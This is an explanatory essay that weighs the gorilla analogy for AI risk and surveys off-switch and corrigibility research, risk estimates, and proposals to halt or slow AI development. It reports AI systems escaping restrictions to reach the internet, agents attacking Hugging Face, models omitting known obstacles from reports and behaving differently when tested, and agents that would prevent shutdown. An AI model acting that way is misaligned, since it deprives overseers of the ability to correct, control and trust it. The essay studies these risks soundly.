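Another hopeful argument is that species with conflicting interests rarely destroy each other. Most cooperate with, avoid or ignore each other. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking the young, which would be easy prey. Researchers think the wolves hold back because they find rodents more easily near the monkeys. Swimmers move away from jellyfish rather than trying to exterminate them, and people rarely think about plankton. On this view, greater ability makes it easier to avoid or cooperate with others as well as to destroy them, so a very capable AI would be no more likely to cause a catastrophe than other species are.

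The fact that most pairs of species coexist is weak evidence that humans and AI would, because most pairs include no species with anything like human power. Counting species also gives each kind of plankton as much weight as gorillas, although humans are much more like the large land mammals that have fared badly beside people. Finally, a survey of living species omits relationships that have already ended in extinction.

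Greater ability has also ended periods of coexistence. For most of history, people left blue whales alone because the whales were too fast and powerful for sailing ships and hand-thrown harpoons. Steamships and exploding harpoons removed that protection, and twentieth-century whalers killed more than 99% of the blue whales around Antarctica. Whalers could have used better ships to avoid the whales, but they had a reason to catch them. How the stronger party uses a new ability depends on what it wants, so the chance of catastrophe may not stay the same as ability grows.

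Stable coexistence between two species can still be terrible for members of the weaker one. People kill vast numbers of mosquitoes every year, and mosquitoes survive as a group because they breed quickly. If AI treated people that way, the human species might survive too, but it would be a catastrophe for the people living through it. Still, a large difference in power doesn't automatically lead to extinction. Coexistence would be more likely if, for example, the two sides wanted different things or the weaker side could do serious harm in a conflict.

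### Ants with human servants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses a thought experiment to explore what treating people well would involve for an AI that wanted to do so. He imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve them, and he writes seven short memoirs by such humans. The humans are meant to do what the ants themselves would want, rather than what people think is good for ants.

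In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear any anteater that comes near. Ants could understand these tasks, but the humans never develop a theory of disease, and the colonies collapse when a mysterious illness strikes. The humans in the second memoir have more freedom and a goal that rewards them for killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the colonies for the satisfaction of killing them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants before it is killed. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

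Several of the other memoirs limit what the humans may do, to avoid both problems. In some, the humans may only give the ants information, but an ant can't understand what a fungus is. In others, the humans may act on their scientific knowledge, but only in ways ants would recognize. They may steer an infected ant away from the colony but may not use an antifungal drug, so many colonies die anyway.

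The humans in the last two memoirs have far more freedom. In one, they treat the anthill as sacred and fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting it. The ants are safe, but they can never spread to other planets, because that would mean changing the anthill. In the final memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand, and decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would no longer be much like an ant.

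He concludes that the ants face a trade-off. If they limit humans to actions they understand, they lose most of the benefits of human intelligence. If they don't, the humans decide what is good for the ants. Vets already make such decisions for gorillas. When they sedate a gorilla to remove a snare, they help it in a way it can't understand or agree to, and it is probably better off.

The comparison with ants exaggerates the problem in one respect, because people can understand explanations and ask questions. Conitzer accepts that if AI is only somewhat more intelligent than people, humans could still contribute usefully to its decisions. He also concedes that some of his scenarios may not be so bad. Many people would probably accept a world without serious diseases even if nobody could visit other planets.

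### The life of a pet

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that even a kind and competent AI would be a disaster for humanity. He recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if people are lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave whose kind master rarely gives him orders is still a slave, because his comfort depends on the master's continuing goodwill.

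The owner of a well-loved dog may walk it twice a day and pay thousands for an operation, but also decides whether it can have puppies, where it lives and when a vet should put it down. Most owners make these decisions with the dog's interests in mind, but the dog can't make them do so. It has to rely on laws that other people wrote and enforce.

One could object that this kind of freedom matters less than Sparrow thinks. Dogs seem content without it, and someone dying of cancer might gladly accept an AI as master in return for a cure. People already live under governments far more powerful than any individual, but citizens can vote, sue, protest or leave, and officials are no more intelligent than the people they govern. Under a superintelligent AI, people might keep such rights only because the AI allowed it.

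Having a say also matters for welfare, because even a kind master can be wrong. Pugs can't tell their owners that the snuffling they find charming is laboured breathing. People could tell an AI that it had misunderstood what was good for them, but if they had no power over it, they could only hope that it would listen.

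## What changes because humans build the machine

The biggest difference between people and the animals in the argument is that people will design any superintelligent AI, while gorillas and dogs had no part in designing humans. People can therefore try to build an AI that wants them to do well, as Hinton hopes, or at least one that lets them switch it off. This mainly affects the premise that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals that give too little weight to human welfare.

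### When a difference matters

To argue from analogy is to infer that two things alike in some ways are probably alike in another. Researchers test drugs on rats because many of a rat's organs work much like a human's. If a drug damages the rats' livers, it may well damage a patient's liver too. It doesn't matter here that rats have tails and humans don't. But rats can't vomit, so they are a poor guide to whether a drug will make people vomit. A difference weakens an analogy if it affects the cause of the predicted result, and defeats it if it removes that cause.

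Gorillas lost control over their future because humans became much more capable, had aims that left little room for gorillas, and met no resistance that could stop them. None of these causes depends on being made of flesh and blood, so a machine's lack of it is irrelevant. Unlike gorillas, however, human designers could influence the machine's aims and keep the means to stop it. They are unlikely to prevent it from becoming capable, because that is what they are trying to achieve. In this respect people are worse off than gorillas, which did not help humans become more capable.

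In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) thinks this difference matters more than the objection that chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never decided what happens to mice. Humans, he writes, "arose through an evolutionary process that chimpanzees did nothing to intentionally steer", whereas people will control many parts of the process that produces AI. Whether they will control it well enough is, he adds, a separate question. He accepts that the analogy is weak but still considers the danger serious. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

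Making something doesn't guarantee control over it. Egypt's sultans built an army of enslaved soldiers, the Mamluks, who later overthrew them. Designing an AI makes people safer from it than gorillas are from humans only if the designers can give it the goals they intend, or find out that they have failed while they can still correct it.

In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), Mike Brock, who writes a newsletter on politics and technology, makes the more basic objection that podcast guests ask listeners to imagine being the animal before anyone has explained what intelligence means. He asks which properties of the animal the software is supposed to share, and says someone still has to show how the machine's abilities would give it power over people who opposed it. He also warns against confusing a goal in the engineering sense with the human experience of wanting something.

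Brock is right about the loose versions of the argument, but his question has an answer. The AI takes the place of humans in the comparison, so it needs the abilities that gave humans power, such as planning, learning from what others know and getting others to cooperate. It also needs aims that disregard the weaker party's interests. It doesn't need feelings, since an engineer who felt nothing could still flood an anthill. Whether an AI would have such aims depends largely on how people build it.

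### What developers can choose

A language model is a program that contains a huge set of adjustable numbers. Developers first show it text with the next word hidden. The training software compares the model's guess with the correct word and changes the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely next time. After trillions of words, the model can write fluently. People or other programs then score its answers, and the software changes the numbers again to make high-scoring answers more likely.

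Developers can intervene at every stage of building a model. They can exclude instructions for making nerve gas from the training text, and give low scores to answers that deceive the user. They can test the finished model in thousands of invented situations, including some where it could gain by cheating. They can also look for patterns in its internal activity that accompany false statements, though they understand only part of what they find. If the model behaves badly, they can retrain it, go back to an earlier version or decide not to release it.

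Gorillas could not shape the first humans the way developers can shape an AI. If they had been able to raise those humans on stories about admirable gorillas, reward gentleness and confine anyone who seemed dangerous, they might be in a much better position today. Developers also have a commercial reason to shape an AI's behavior, because few customers want an assistant that ignores instructions.

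In the optimistic case, developers learn from weak models, whose mistakes are usually small, and apply the lessons to stronger ones, so they don't have to succeed at the first attempt. This works only if the lessons still hold when a model becomes much more capable, and if developers find serious faults while they can still act on them.

### Dogs as a rival comparison

People have already changed the temperament of another species. Dogs descend from wolves, and after at least 15,000 years alongside people, most are safe to keep in a house with children. If AI turned out like dogs, its abilities would serve people because people had repeatedly kept the versions that behaved well.

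Selection of this kind can work quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms and allowed only the tamest to have cubs. The foxes weren't quite wild to begin with, because their ancestors came from Canadian farms that had probably already favoured calmer animals. By the sixth generation some cubs whimpered for attention and licked people's hands, and by the twentieth about a third did.

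AI developers have some advantages over Belyaev. They can run a model through thousands of tests in a day, while he had to wait a year for each new generation of foxes. Unlike him, they can also examine the inside of the system while it makes a decision, and restore it to an earlier version.

No breeder has had to judge the temperament of an animal cleverer than the breeder. Carlsmith notes that people already create new agents by breeding and genetically modifying animals, but that these animals can't plan or communicate as humans do. A fox cub that lets people stroke it really is tame, at least with those people, because it can't work out that tame foxes get to breed. A sufficiently capable AI could work out what its testers hoped to see, so its good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence of how it would behave outside them.

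Mistakes in building AI could also do far more harm than mistakes in breeding dogs. The United States has more than 80 million dogs, and they kill a few dozen people a year. People can tolerate this rate because one bad dog can do only limited harm and the dogs around it don't share its temper, but a million copies of an AI would share any flaw in the original. Some breeders have also wanted dogs that guard or fight rather than gentle ones, and some governments would want AI for similar purposes.

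Dog breeding is good evidence that people can shape the aims of a less capable being, and this is a reason for optimism about fairly weak AI. It provides little evidence about an AI that understood the selection process better than the people running it.

### Evolution and contraception

Pessimists give more weight to how little of a modern AI people design in detail. Programmers write each rule of ordinary software and can usually find the line that caused a fault. Developers of a language model write the training software and choose the data, but training sets the model's numerical parameters. Ngo told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* that people understand AI much less well than aeroplanes or rockets. He said that the design comes from training algorithms, which people mostly set up and let run, and that he would feel much better if people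 really knew what they were doing.

Human evolution is the usual example of how this could go wrong. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more surviving descendants. It gave people a liking for sex, an attachment to their children and a desire for status, rather than the goal of having as many descendants as possible. If people had that goal, men would compete to donate to sperm banks. Their actual desires usually led to children until contraception let people satisfy many of them without having any. In South Korea, women now have fewer than one child each on average.

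Training might likewise reward an AI for helping people but leave it with some other goal that had produced the same behaviour during training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues found a small example of this in 2022. They trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. Because it had played well throughout training, nobody could tell from its scores that it had learned to head for the end of the level rather than the coin.

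Critics make several good objections to the comparison with evolution. Evolution had no intentions and couldn't look ahead. A developer who noticed an AI's equivalent of contraception could change the training the same week, whereas evolution needs many generations to respond, and the contraceptive pill is only about three generations old. Evolution also shapes brains indirectly, through genes that influence how a brain grows and learns but can't contain everything a person comes to believe or want. Training adjusts the model's numbers directly after every batch of examples. On this view, training is more like what a person learns during a lifetime, and parents often do pass on their values.

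Another difference is that early humans had no concept of genetic success, so they could hardly have made it their goal. Language models learn from text full of discussion about honesty, kindness and what people want, so training might more easily turn one of these ideas into a goal. Evolution's record is also less bad than the example suggests, since most people still want children and there are more than eight billion humans.

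These objections show that human evolution is a poor basis for predicting that training will fail. But good behaviour in training can still come from the wrong goal, as the coin game shows without any appeal to evolution. The developers' greatest advantage is that they can correct mistakes quickly, but they can only correct the mistakes they notice.

Ngo draws a more hopeful lesson from evolution. He told Filan that humans evolved to be especially good at expanding into new areas, gathering resources and fighting, rather than at mathematics or economics. Developers could train AI in a different order, so that it first overtook people at useful and less worrying work, including research on making AI safe. So far the order has been less favorable. The two models that OpenAI released in November 2026 met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity abilities, probably in part because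 skill at writing software also helps with breaking into it.

### The off-switch example

Russell proposes building a machine that tries to satisfy people but is unsure what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, shows when such a machine would let people switch it off.

Suppose a household robot is considering whether to repaint the kitchen. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner would love the result, which it values at +10, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, at −10. If it starts painting without asking, the average result is

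0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it does nothing, the result is 0. It could also tell her the plan and wait. If she knows what she likes, she will let it paint when the result would be good and switch it off when the result would be bad. The average is then

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does better by 4 if it leaves her in charge. It doesn't need to value obedience to do so, because her decision gives it useful information about the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine like this never does worse by deferring to a rational human, and does strictly better as long as it is uncertain whether the action would turn out well or badly.

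The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If *p* is the probability that the owner would like the kitchen, painting without asking is worth 20*p* − 10 and asking is worth 10*p*. For any *p* of at least one half, the gain from asking is therefore

10(1 − *p*).

Owners also make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula for a human who sometimes chooses wrongly. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *q*, asking is worth 10*p* − 10*q* in this example. The robot should ask only if *q* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

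| Chance that she would like it | Paint without asking | Ask a perfect judge | Gain from asking | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of what its owner wants gains nothing by asking even a perfect judge, and it will prefer to ignore an owner who makes any mistakes. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. However, a superintelligent AI might consider all humans as unreliable as toddlers. It could be right about their judgment in engineering or medicine and still be wrong about their judgment of what they value, which they presumably know better than it does.

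Developers can't solve this just by making the machine extremely unsure. An assistant with no idea what its owner wants can't pick a plan worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty made the machine less useful, and that the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A company would therefore have a reason to make its assistant more confident.

The result also depends on what each side knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who wants an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer's operating system is old or new, and only the AI knows which of the two its deletion program suits. A matching program scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. A new program would crash the old system and score −5, while an old program would fail on the new system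 and score −1. If the four combinations are equally likely and the AI always asks before running the program, their best possible average is 1. If the AI runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones, the average rises to 1.75.

An AI with exactly the same aims as a perfectly rational person can still do better by sometimes not deferring to that person. The two could avoid the problem if either could tell the other everything relevant. But a superintelligence might know too much for anyone to take in, and Garber and colleagues show that an AI that already knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. Giving the person more information can even make the AI defer less.

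Other assumptions are just as important. The example assumes that asking has no downside and involves only one decision. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that the machine might mishear or misread the person's answer. It might also use a decision rule under which more information isn't always worth having, which is true of some cautious rules. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programmers can accidentally remove the incentive by making a mistake in the machine's model of what people value. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the result doesn't apply to a machine that treats its goal as settled, because it learns nothing from a person's attempt to stop it.

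Researchers have looked for designs that don't rely on the machine being uncertain. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving a machine separate scores for safety and for its task, with the task score mattering only when safety scores are tied. No amount of success at the task could make up for disabling the off switch. The problem remains difficult, though. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some harmless-looking conditions will often try to prevent people from pressing a shutdown button or to get them to press it.

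Whether a machine tries to stay in operation depends on its goals, and the off-switch example still shows that a designer who could choose those goals could sometimes give it a reason to accept being stopped. The comparison with gorillas leaves this out. Today's developers can't write such a goal directly into a language model, and Neth observes that nothing in the design of current models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these proofs. Developers would have to produce the right kind of uncertainty through training and then check whether they had succeeded.

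### OpenAI's decisions in late 2026

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorized to do. Gorillas never had the power to test humans and hold them back in this way. OpenAI used that power over its model even though it meant giving up the income from selling it, at least for a time.

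Withholding a model from customers doesn't protect anyone from what it does before release. On September 20, a model that OpenAI was still training gained limited internet access despite the company's restrictions. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The article summarizes OpenAI's November 18 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, in which the company also said the Hugging Face attack had shown that it could not rely on isolation alone.

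OpenAI has since cut off the environments where it trains its leading models from the live internet, and it requires more evidence of good behaviour during training. On November 9, it introduced Control Room, a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. The system works in the computing infrastructure and doesn't depend on each project having its own off switch, but somebody still has to notice a problem and give the command. A week later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

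The next release came about seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. On November 17, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, Sol. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, on most tests of whether they behaved as intended. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested.

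Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone don't establish this, but they aren't very reassuring either. People have a harder time supervising a model's work when it leaves known obstacles out of its reports, and good test results are harder to interpret if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

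РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports on a December 2026 article in which OpenAI accepted that a model can pass its safety tests and still behave differently in real work. "Measuring alignment is difficult," the company wrote when it announced the article. But it also found that models more inclined to reason about how they would be scored obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for bad behaviour.

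Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in its own image, and the outside assessors had only just begun their work. The evidence shows that the company can stop a model and sometimes does, but finds some faults only after they have caused an incident. Filan asked Ngo why anyone would go ahead with a system they had good reason to think was dangerous. Ngo answered that they might not believe the arguments, or might worry that a competitor or another country would build it first. Gorillas never had this choice, and it helps people only if developers are willing to hold back when they stand to lose something by it.

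## What the comparison implies about building superintelligent AI

How much developers should be willing to give up depends on how dangerous superintelligent AI would be. People who take the comparison with animals seriously disagree widely about this. Some conclude only that building superintelligent AI calls for caution. Others conclude that humans could lose control of it, that humans probably will, or that everyone will die.

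### From caution to extinction

The comparison is almost enough by itself to justify caution. If a machine could plausibly end up deciding the fate of humans, people have a reason to be careful about building it, even without proof that this will happen. Engineers likewise test bridges without proof that they will fall.

Showing that humans could lose control of AI requires a believable account of how it would happen. The comparison doesn't provide one, because gorillas neither built humans nor could switch them off. An AI would need goals its makers didn't intend, the ability to plan around people, and access to money, computers or human help before anyone stopped it. There is some evidence that AI can acquire unintended goals and get into computers without permission, but nobody has yet seen an AI that could withstand a determined effort to stop it.

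The claim that humans will probably lose control requires it to be likely, not just possible, that developers will fail to give AI the goals they want, release it anyway, and then fail to correct the mistake. What happened to gorillas is not evidence of how skilful or careful AI developers will be.

For everyone to die, an AI in control would also need a reason to kill people or to take what they need to live. It would have to lack even the slight concern for people, or use for them, that might lead it to spare a few thousand. Mammoths are a better precedent for this than gorillas, which are still alive. But people have driven some species extinct and spared others, so the comparison with animals can't show which would happen to humans.

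### Losing control without dying out

People could lose their say over humanity's future and still survive, as horses and dogs have. This disempowerment is easy to confuse with extinction because an AI that killed everyone would also have ended humanity's say over its future. Disempowerment wouldn't require a single AI to rule the world. Carlsmith points out that no person or institution rules the world today, and chimpanzees are still powerless in it.

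Humans could also lose power without a fight. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others that describes the economy, government and other parts of society each drifting away from human influence. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to society, similarly described people handing over more and more power as AI automates more of the economy. Guarding laboratories against bioweapons might prevent a massacre, but it would not stop this gradual loss of power.

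Some people might accept a future in which AI holds much of the power. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI could even turn out to be right, particularly if the AIs were conscious and cooperative. He worries that humans would lose power without choosing to.

Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes using "existential risk" mainly for extinction, because most of the debate is about extinction. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" for anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which can include permanent disempowerment.

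An estimate of the chance of "doom" can change a great deal with the definition. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in some way within the same ten years at 46%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists only the 46%, beside other people's estimates, though it warns that definitions of "doom" vary.

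### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate is useful because he shows how he reached it. He split the argument into six steps, all concerning the period up to 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at skills that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 65% |
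| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build a version that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than one that would but still looks attractive to release | 40% | 21% |
| Some released systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| Their disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

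The total is therefore

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%.

The two 40% estimates lower the total the most. Carlsmith thought developers might be able to train away most attempts to gain power, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. He also thought $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was still very far from the loss of human control over everything.

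Small changes in the estimates have a large effect on the result. If both figures of 40% become 60%, the total rises to about 12%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the steps, his totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Human power over other species doesn't appear in Carlsmith's calculation. At most it is one reason to think that an AI seeking power would succeed, which is only part of the argument. The other steps are about engineering, business and government.

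Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make the answer too low, a problem Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are often reluctant to call anything more than 90% likely. If they give each step 90%, the result is 53% for six steps and 35% for ten, even if the evidence for every step is overwhelming. Someone who gave all six steps the same probability would have to put each at at least about 89% to conclude that humans will probably lose control.

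It is also hard to imagine the earlier steps as having really happened. If AI had already done $1 trillion of damage despite years of warnings, governments and companies would have proved bad at controlling it, so the chance of something worse should be higher than it seems today. The catastrophe could also happen without all six steps. Carlsmith's examples include someone building dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

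Carlsmith checked his answer by using three steps instead of six, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original steps. But the objection doesn't show that the true figure is higher, since using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also had reasons to think his estimate might be too high. Most of the people he discussed AI with were already worried about it, and detailed stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong.

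### What experts estimate

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers for their estimates several times. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10% responded, and AI Impacts kept 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

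The researchers gave a median chance of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Some gave much higher figures, which raised the average to 18.3%. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the average 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Other groups answered different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

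| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | Median 10% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | About 0.4% |
| 272 experts from 37 countries | Late 2025 | A catastrophe by 2030 from each of 24 AI risks | Over 10% for 18 of the risks |

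Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly over a few years. Nobody knows whether that skill extends to questions about 2100. The 272 experts took part in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that used the Delphi method, in which people give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Their results look alarming partly because the study used a low threshold for catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that losses of more than $100 billion were enough, so a single disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina would have qualified.

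Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. Attendees of a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of around 50% to nearly the same question AI Impacts had asked. AI Impacts' own sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less. Wording can also make a large difference. The surveyed researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2098.

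*The AI Risk Spectrum* gives individual estimates ranging from less than 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Yudkowsky's above 95%. It gives Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives 50%. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade. Christiano said the same week that there was a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

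These figures show that many well-informed people take the danger seriously, but they are judgments about something that has never happened. AI Impacts' median of 10% doesn't confirm Carlsmith's revised estimate, because many researchers have presumably read the same arguments, and the survey question also covered people misusing AI, which he left out.

### Halting development

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of superintelligent AI. They rely most on the premise that its goals would leave too little room for human welfare, which they consider almost certain with current methods. According to AI Frontiers, they point out, like others who draw on human evolution, that a taste for sugar led people to invent sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

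One company could not halt the development of superintelligent AI alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that all the relevant companies and governments would have to coordinate globally. Yudkowsky and Soares take hope from the Cold War and the recovery of the ozone layer, when countries cooperated to avoid disaster. But it is harder for inspectors to check what every large data centre is computing than to count missiles.

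The strongest objection to a long halt is that it could lead to a great many preventable deaths if the danger is smaller than its supporters think. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent half of these deaths. Each year of delay would then mean 30 million more deaths, or nearly 0.4% of the world's population. If only people alive today count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

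Someone who thinks the risk is 10% could therefore justify a delay of a year or two that reduced it to 9%. For the same person, a halt of more than about 27 years would lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the risk completely. For someone who puts the risk at 95%, a halt of many decades would be worthwhile. The calculation leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out, and counting them makes a long halt much easier to justify. It also assumes that AI would start saving lives on this scale immediately, which makes delay look worse than it probably would be.

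### Slowing down

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

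He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democracies seek cooperation with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the problems of later ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

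Amodei relies on developers being able to give AI good enough goals if they have more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He mentions AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He now wants legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

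Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind welcomed Amodei's plan, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (The Indian Express). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work.

The plan's greatest weakness is that it may not provide as much time as intended. If American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, they can't slow down by two years and stay ahead unless China also slows down or falls further behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. These might extend the lead but could also make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate. Anthropic is also preparing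 to sell shares to the public, so Amodei has a financial interest in a plan that lets the company continue.

### Taking part

Musk builds AI because he thinks he can't stop it. When he launched xAI, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying he could "either be a spectator or a participant", and that a spectator could do little to influence the outcome. According to 凤凰网, he gave much the same reason in his 2026 interview with Isaacson and also said that a curious AI might prefer humanity to continue.

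Musk's decision relies on the claims that others will build superintelligence anyway and that his involvement will make it safer, neither of which is about animals. In July 2026 he went further, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Elon Musk, interviu*. He still saw a 10–20% chance of AI destroying humanity, but said people probably shouldn't press a button to stop it even if one existed, because the most likely result was abundance for everyone.

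Musk may be right that he can't stop AI by himself, but the same reasoning can keep everyone racing. Suppose five companies each believe that the risk is 10% if they race and 2% if they all slow down. A company that slows down alone loses money and barely changes the risk, so each keeps racing, although all five would prefer an agreement to slow down. People who entered the field to make AI safer have also added competitors. Musk helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, Anthropic later split off from OpenAI, and then Musk founded xAI. Amodei faces a similar objection and concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

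Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during one of OpenAI's own tests.

### Building it differently or preparing for failure

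Russell wants developers to build machines that are uncertain about human goals, like the robot in the off-switch example. He assumes that people can choose an AI's goals, and hopes to make the premise about harmful goals false. The main objection is that nobody knows how to reliably give today's language models this uncertainty. Even if someone found a way, it might make AI more expensive or less capable, and Carlsmith notes that companies that accepted these drawbacks would be at a disadvantage against less careful ones. In October 2025 Russell signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support.

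Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate on resilience, which means making society better at preventing, withstanding and recovering from harm. For example, they want better software security and more reporting of accidents. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few organizations, because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone. Their approach depends on the view that more capable AI would not necessarily gain power over people. It would be useful even if superintelligence never arrives, since better security also protects hospitals from ordinary criminals.

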